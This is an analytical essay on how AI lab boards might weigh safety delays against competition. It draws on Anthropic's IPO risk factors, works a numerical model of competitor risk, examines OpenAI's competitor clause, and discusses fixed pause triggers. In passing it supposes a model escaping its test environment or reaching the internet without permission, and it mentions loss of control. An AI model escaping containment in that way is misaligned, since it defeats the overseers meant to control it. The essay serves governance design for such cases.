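US securities law requires a company that sells shares to the public to describe the main ways investors could lose money. Anthropic used 93 of its prospectus's 335 pages for these risk factors, while SpaceX used 38 of more than 250, according to KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). Companies write risk factors partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the list doesn't show how likely Anthropic thinks each risk is.

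Anthropic warns that caution could hurt its business, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less constrained competitors, and pauses in training could delay revenue. The article also reports that more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, so Anthropic can't rely on older models for long.

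Too little caution could also hurt the business. Anthropic expects that a serious incident involving any lab's model could cause a public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models had not caused it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company also concedes a catastrophe could cause more damage than the whole insurance industry can cover. According to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, competitive pressure that pulled Anthropic away from its mission could damage the culture it considers essential to its success.

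A director could cite the prospectus for or against a delay. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic presented the same delay to pretraining as a risk to investors in October and as safety leadership in November. Both descriptions can be true, since a delay can reduce revenue while benefiting the public.

Anthropic describes most of these dangers by their effect on its business, because that is what investors need to know, but it doesn't tell them how its directors would choose between revenue and safety. The company says it regularly judges whether a model is safe enough to release, and can't guarantee that it will judge correctly (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). It also doesn't promise to succeed at its mission, writing, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026).

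Anthropic's spending commitments are among its more ordinary risk factors, but they may matter most for its ability to slow down. Since late 2025, it has committed to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, however well the business does. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion in hand before the listing, so Anthropic can probably afford a delay of a few months. A much longer delay could be hard to afford if revenue fell. When directors approve such contracts, they also limit how long a later board can pause.

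### Two reasons to want the lead

Managers can defend a lab's competitive position because it is profitable, or because they think the world is safer with a careful lab in the lead. The two reasons are easy to confuse, since both are usually arguments for going faster.

A public-interest director should give profit much less weight than a shareholder would. If a delay sends customers from Anthropic to Google, Anthropic's shareholders lose money. But Google's shareholders gain some, and most customers still get a good product, so the public as a whole loses much less than Anthropic does.

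Shareholders also don't bear the full cost of a disaster. Suppose a release carries a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, for an expected damage of $100 billion. If the lab is worth $1.3 trillion, its shareholders can't lose more than that, so their expected loss is at most $13 billion. A release that earned them $50 billion would be a good bet for them, even though the expected damage, most of which would fall on other people, is twice that amount.

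Directors who discount profit should still consider it. The law requires Anthropic's directors to weigh shareholders' returns, and a lab that runs out of money can't do safety research. The need for money is part of the claim that a careful lab makes the world safer, so directors should examine it when they evaluate that claim.

Directors can't dismiss that claim either, because a director who cares only about restraint can cause the harm they wanted to prevent. The law professor Jesse Fried and his co-authors call this the "Ben & Jerry's risk", according to Fortune (2026). When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local company, which kept selling the ice cream there.

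A lab can justify going faster to protect its lead only if it is more careful than the lab that would replace it, is likely to lose the lead by holding back, and will use the lead for safety if it keeps it. Any one of these conditions can be false while the others are true.

Some outsiders doubt that even the labs with the best reputations are careful enough. Tech Trenches notes that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic is not a safe lab. A lab can be unsafe and still be safer than its competitors. But to judge whether theirs is, directors need evidence about competitors, such as whether those labs test their models before using them internally, and not just a list of their own lab's good practices.

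How a lab will use its lead is also uncertain. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, said the company doesn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. More time could be very valuable to a lab in that position. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that the company will lose to its competitors without it. If a lab uses its lead to build the next model sooner, safety researchers don't get more time.

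At most one lab can be the most careful, but insiders at any lab have several reasons to believe theirs is. Many own shares, and the belief lets them think that what makes them rich also protects the public. They have also spent years building the lab, and people who stop believing in its approach tend to leave, as the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon did in September. Those who stay know their own lab's precautions in detail but hear about competitors mostly when something goes wrong.

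Even if insiders are biased, they know more than anyone else about their own models and may have good information about competitors from new recruits. A director can check for bias by imagining another lab making the same argument. If Anthropic's managers wouldn't accept "we have to stay ahead because we're the careful ones" from Meta, they should be able to explain what is different about Anthropic.

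### When holding back lowers the total risk

Suppose, using invented figures, that a lab's next model has a 4% chance of causing grave harm and a competitor's has a 5% chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the models causes grave harm is 8.8%. Holding back would cut the lab's own risk from 4% to 2%.

If the competitor becomes a little more dangerous as a result, and its risk rises from 5% to 6%, the total falls to 8% and the delay is worthwhile. If its risk rises to 8%, the total rises to 10% and the delay has made things worse. The break-even point is 7%, where the competitor adds exactly the two percentage points that the lab removed. So holding back lowers the total risk if:

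**the rise in competitors' risk < the fall in the lab's own risk**

This treats both kinds of harm as equally bad. If one would be much worse, the directors should multiply each change in probability by the size of the harm.

A delay might raise the competitor's risk if the competitor takes the lead and hurries to keep it. The expected increase is the chance that the delay gives the competitor the lead, multiplied by the difference between its risk when leading and when behind. Suppose the competitor's risk is 5% if it stays behind and 9% if it leads. A delay with a 50% chance of giving it the lead then adds two percentage points to its risk, so the delay breaks even if it lowers the firm's own risk by two points.

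With a long lead, that chance might be only 25%, and the competitor's risk rises to 6%. With a short lead, it might be 75%, and the risk rises to 8%. So the same delay can be right for a lab far ahead but wrong for one barely ahead. On similar reasoning, Anthropic's policy requires a delay if the company has a significant lead.

The result can reverse if the competitor might copy the delay. Suppose the lead is short, but there's a 50% chance that the competitor delays too, which would cut its risk from 8% to 3%. Its average risk is then 5.5%, and the total falls to 7.5%. Even a 20% chance of imitation would be enough to break even.

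| What the lab does | Its own risk | Competitor's risk | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on | 4% | 5% | 9% |
| Delays with a long lead | 2% | 6% | 8% |
| Delays with a short lead | 2% | 8% | 10% |
| Delays with a short lead and a 50% chance of imitation | 2% | 5.5% | 7.5% |
| Makes its tests safer without delaying | 3% | 5% | 8% |

The last row depends on the kind of restraint. Better monitoring during tests may reduce risk less than a long delay would, but it gives the competitor no advantage if it doesn't slow the lab down. A board should therefore require all the precautions that cause little or no delay before considering whether a longer delay would reduce risk enough to be justified. In this example, if a lab with a short lead has already cut its risk to 3%, a delay would lower that risk by only one more percentage point while raising its competitor's risk by three.

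A lab that isn't leading can't hand the lead to a competitor by delaying, so any reduction in its own risk is a gain for safety unless the delay makes competitors more dangerous in some other way. The directors of a lab in third place therefore have a much weaker safety reason to refuse a delay than the leader's directors do, although they may have a strong commercial reason.

The numbers for a real decision would be very rough, and nobody has measured how much a pause changes a competitor's risk. The four episodes of restraint in 2026 can't show this, because the competitors had probably planned their releases already. But directors can still use the condition to work out what managers must believe to justify going ahead, and ask them to defend it. In this example, if managers think a delay has only a 25% chance of giving the competitor the lead, they must believe the competitor would be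 more than eight points riskier in front than behind.

Directors should be equally skeptical about how much a delay would improve safety. If it would cut the lab's own risk only from 4% to 3.5%, perhaps because the safety team has no clear use for the extra time, a rise of half a percentage point in the competitor's risk would cancel the benefit.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards a model needs as its capabilities grow. The April 2025 version includes a clause saying that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI can revise the framework at any time, so its directors should first check whether the current version still has this clause and whether its terms have changed.

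The 2025 clause sets four conditions for an adjustment. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the situation has changed. It must also judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

These are real constraints, and the public announcement would let outsiders object. But it is easy to be more protective than a careless competitor. If safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100 and the competitor scored 20, OpenAI could drop from 90 to 21 and still meet the condition. How far OpenAI can lower its safeguards therefore depends mostly on the judgment about overall risk, and the clause sets no numerical threshold for "meaningfully".

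How well the reasoning works depends on the danger. If anyone can already get instructions for a weapon from a competitor's model, a refusal by OpenAI's model may stop few attackers. But if one of OpenAI's own models escaped from a test, a competitor's unsafe model wouldn't make the escape any less harmful, and the two risks add up. Directors could reasonably accept the clause for some kinds of misuse and reject it for loss of control.

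They should also compare each adjustment with the original standard, not just the previous one. If the lab weakens its safeguards five times and adds 0.4 percentage points of risk each time, any one change may look too small to matter, but together they add two points, as much risk as the whole delay removed in the example above.

OpenAI's directors could also copy Anthropic's rule that its board and trust must approve any decision that rests largely on competitors' risks. The Safety and Security Committee could insist on a vote of its members before managers use the clause.

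### What to ask management

Directors usually see a decision after managers have settled on a recommendation, so they need questions that bring out what the recommendation depends on.

- **What could go wrong before release, and who disagrees with this plan?** Rosenbacke and colleagues want someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on going ahead to challenge each important decision beforehand. The directors should see the objection in writing, with management's answer.
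- **Which precautions would cost us almost no time, and have we taken all of them?** If the answer is no, it's too early to discuss a delay.
- **Which competitor would overtake us, with what, and by when?** Managers should write down a prediction. If they said Google would take the lead within six weeks and it didn't, directors should trust the next such prediction less.
- **Why would that competitor be more dangerous in the lead?** A good answer would cite specific practices that an outside evaluator could confirm.
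- **If we stay ahead, what will we do with the time?** Directors should expect dates, staff and computing power for particular safety work, and should check later that managers delivered them.
- **How long could we stop before we ran short of money?** Directors should ask this before they approve a large computing contract, when the answer can still change.
- **If we order a stop and our competitors carry on, will it hold?** The answer should say who would try to reverse it.

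Rosenbacke and colleagues also suggest that labs publish how long they take to build a model and how long they take to check one. Suppose a lab finishes a model every seven weeks, but its only safety team checks models one at a time and needs nine weeks to check each one properly. The team falls two weeks further behind with every model, so after five models it is ten weeks behind. Managers must then hire more people, build more slowly or check less. Directors who see only a completed safety report for each model might not notice which option the managers chose.

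Directors should question other people besides the chief executive. They can put the same questions separately to the head of safety, a senior researcher and an embedded evaluator, and then ask why their answers differ. This takes longer, but the board can then show a court that its decision was informed.

### Limits fixed in advance

A board can also decide what would make it slow down before the pressure starts. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a stock exchange, which halts trading when prices fall by a preset amount, so nobody has to make that decision in a panic. US exchanges, for example, stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day.

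A fixed limit makes it harder for a chief executive to argue that one model is an exception. Staff know what to expect, and outsiders can tell when a lab has broken its commitment. But the comparison with exchanges has an important flaw, because a trading halt stops every trader at once, while a lab's limit stops only that lab. A competitor that knows the limit can plan around it.

Fixed limits also become outdated. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced some quantitative limits in its Responsible Scaling Policy with more qualitative ones. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, SaferAI, which rates labs' risk management, cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9 within a week and to 1.7 a year later. The newsletter notes that Anthropic loosened its limits at ever higher valuations and dropped its pledge to pause in the month it raised $30 billion. This timing suggests that money may have influenced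 the changes, but the models were also becoming more capable and harder to test, which would have made the old limits less practical anyway.

Directors who decide case by case avoid outdated limits and can consider how large the lead is and whether competitors are likely to follow. But they then make each decision when a launch is near, customers are waiting and managers have the most reason to exaggerate what a delay would cost. A board that would have chosen restraint a year earlier might well approve the launch.

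Whether a board should fix a limit in advance probably depends on what it is trying to limit. It's easy to tell whether monitoring was on during a test, whether a model reached the internet without permission, or whether an evaluator has finished a report, so a board can set rules about these and expect them to last. Capability thresholds and the right length of a delay are harder to set in advance, because they depend on uncertain tests and on what competitors do.

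A board can combine a fixed rule with the directors' judgment by setting the trigger and the default response in advance but allowing exceptions. For example, if a model breaks out of its test environment, training stops automatically and restarts only after two thirds of the directors approve written reasons for restarting. If the directors can't agree, training stays stopped, whereas it would continue if they had to vote to pause it.

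Any such limit is only as durable as the rule that creates it.

| Where the limit is | Who can remove it |
|---|---|
| A board resolution or company policy | A majority of directors, possibly at their next meeting |
| The company's charter | Directors and shareholders together, with the consent of anyone else the charter names |
| A contract with an outsider | Both parties, or the company alone if it is willing to pay for breaking it |
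| A law | The legislature |

Directors can't easily make a safety limit last by passing a resolution that forbids their successors to change it. In 1998, Delaware's Supreme Court struck down a takeover defence that would have restricted a newly elected board for six months, because only the charter could limit directors' basic authority in that way. A board that wants to bind later boards therefore needs shareholders to approve a charter amendment.

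At Anthropic, the founders control the shareholder vote. They could help the directors put a limit into the charter, but they could probably also help a later board remove it. Requiring the Long-Term Benefit Trust's consent as well would make removal harder, although the trust also elects most of the directors and might agree with them. A contract requiring Anthropic to destroy a model if the company broke the limit would be stricter in theory, but creditors, and perhaps the government, would try to stop anyone from enforcing it.

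A limit in the charter can be useful even if it isn't permanent. The charter could let directors repeal the limit by a simple majority, but only after 60 days' public notice. A lab that releases a model every seven weeks then couldn't repeal the limit in time to release a model that the limit had just blocked.
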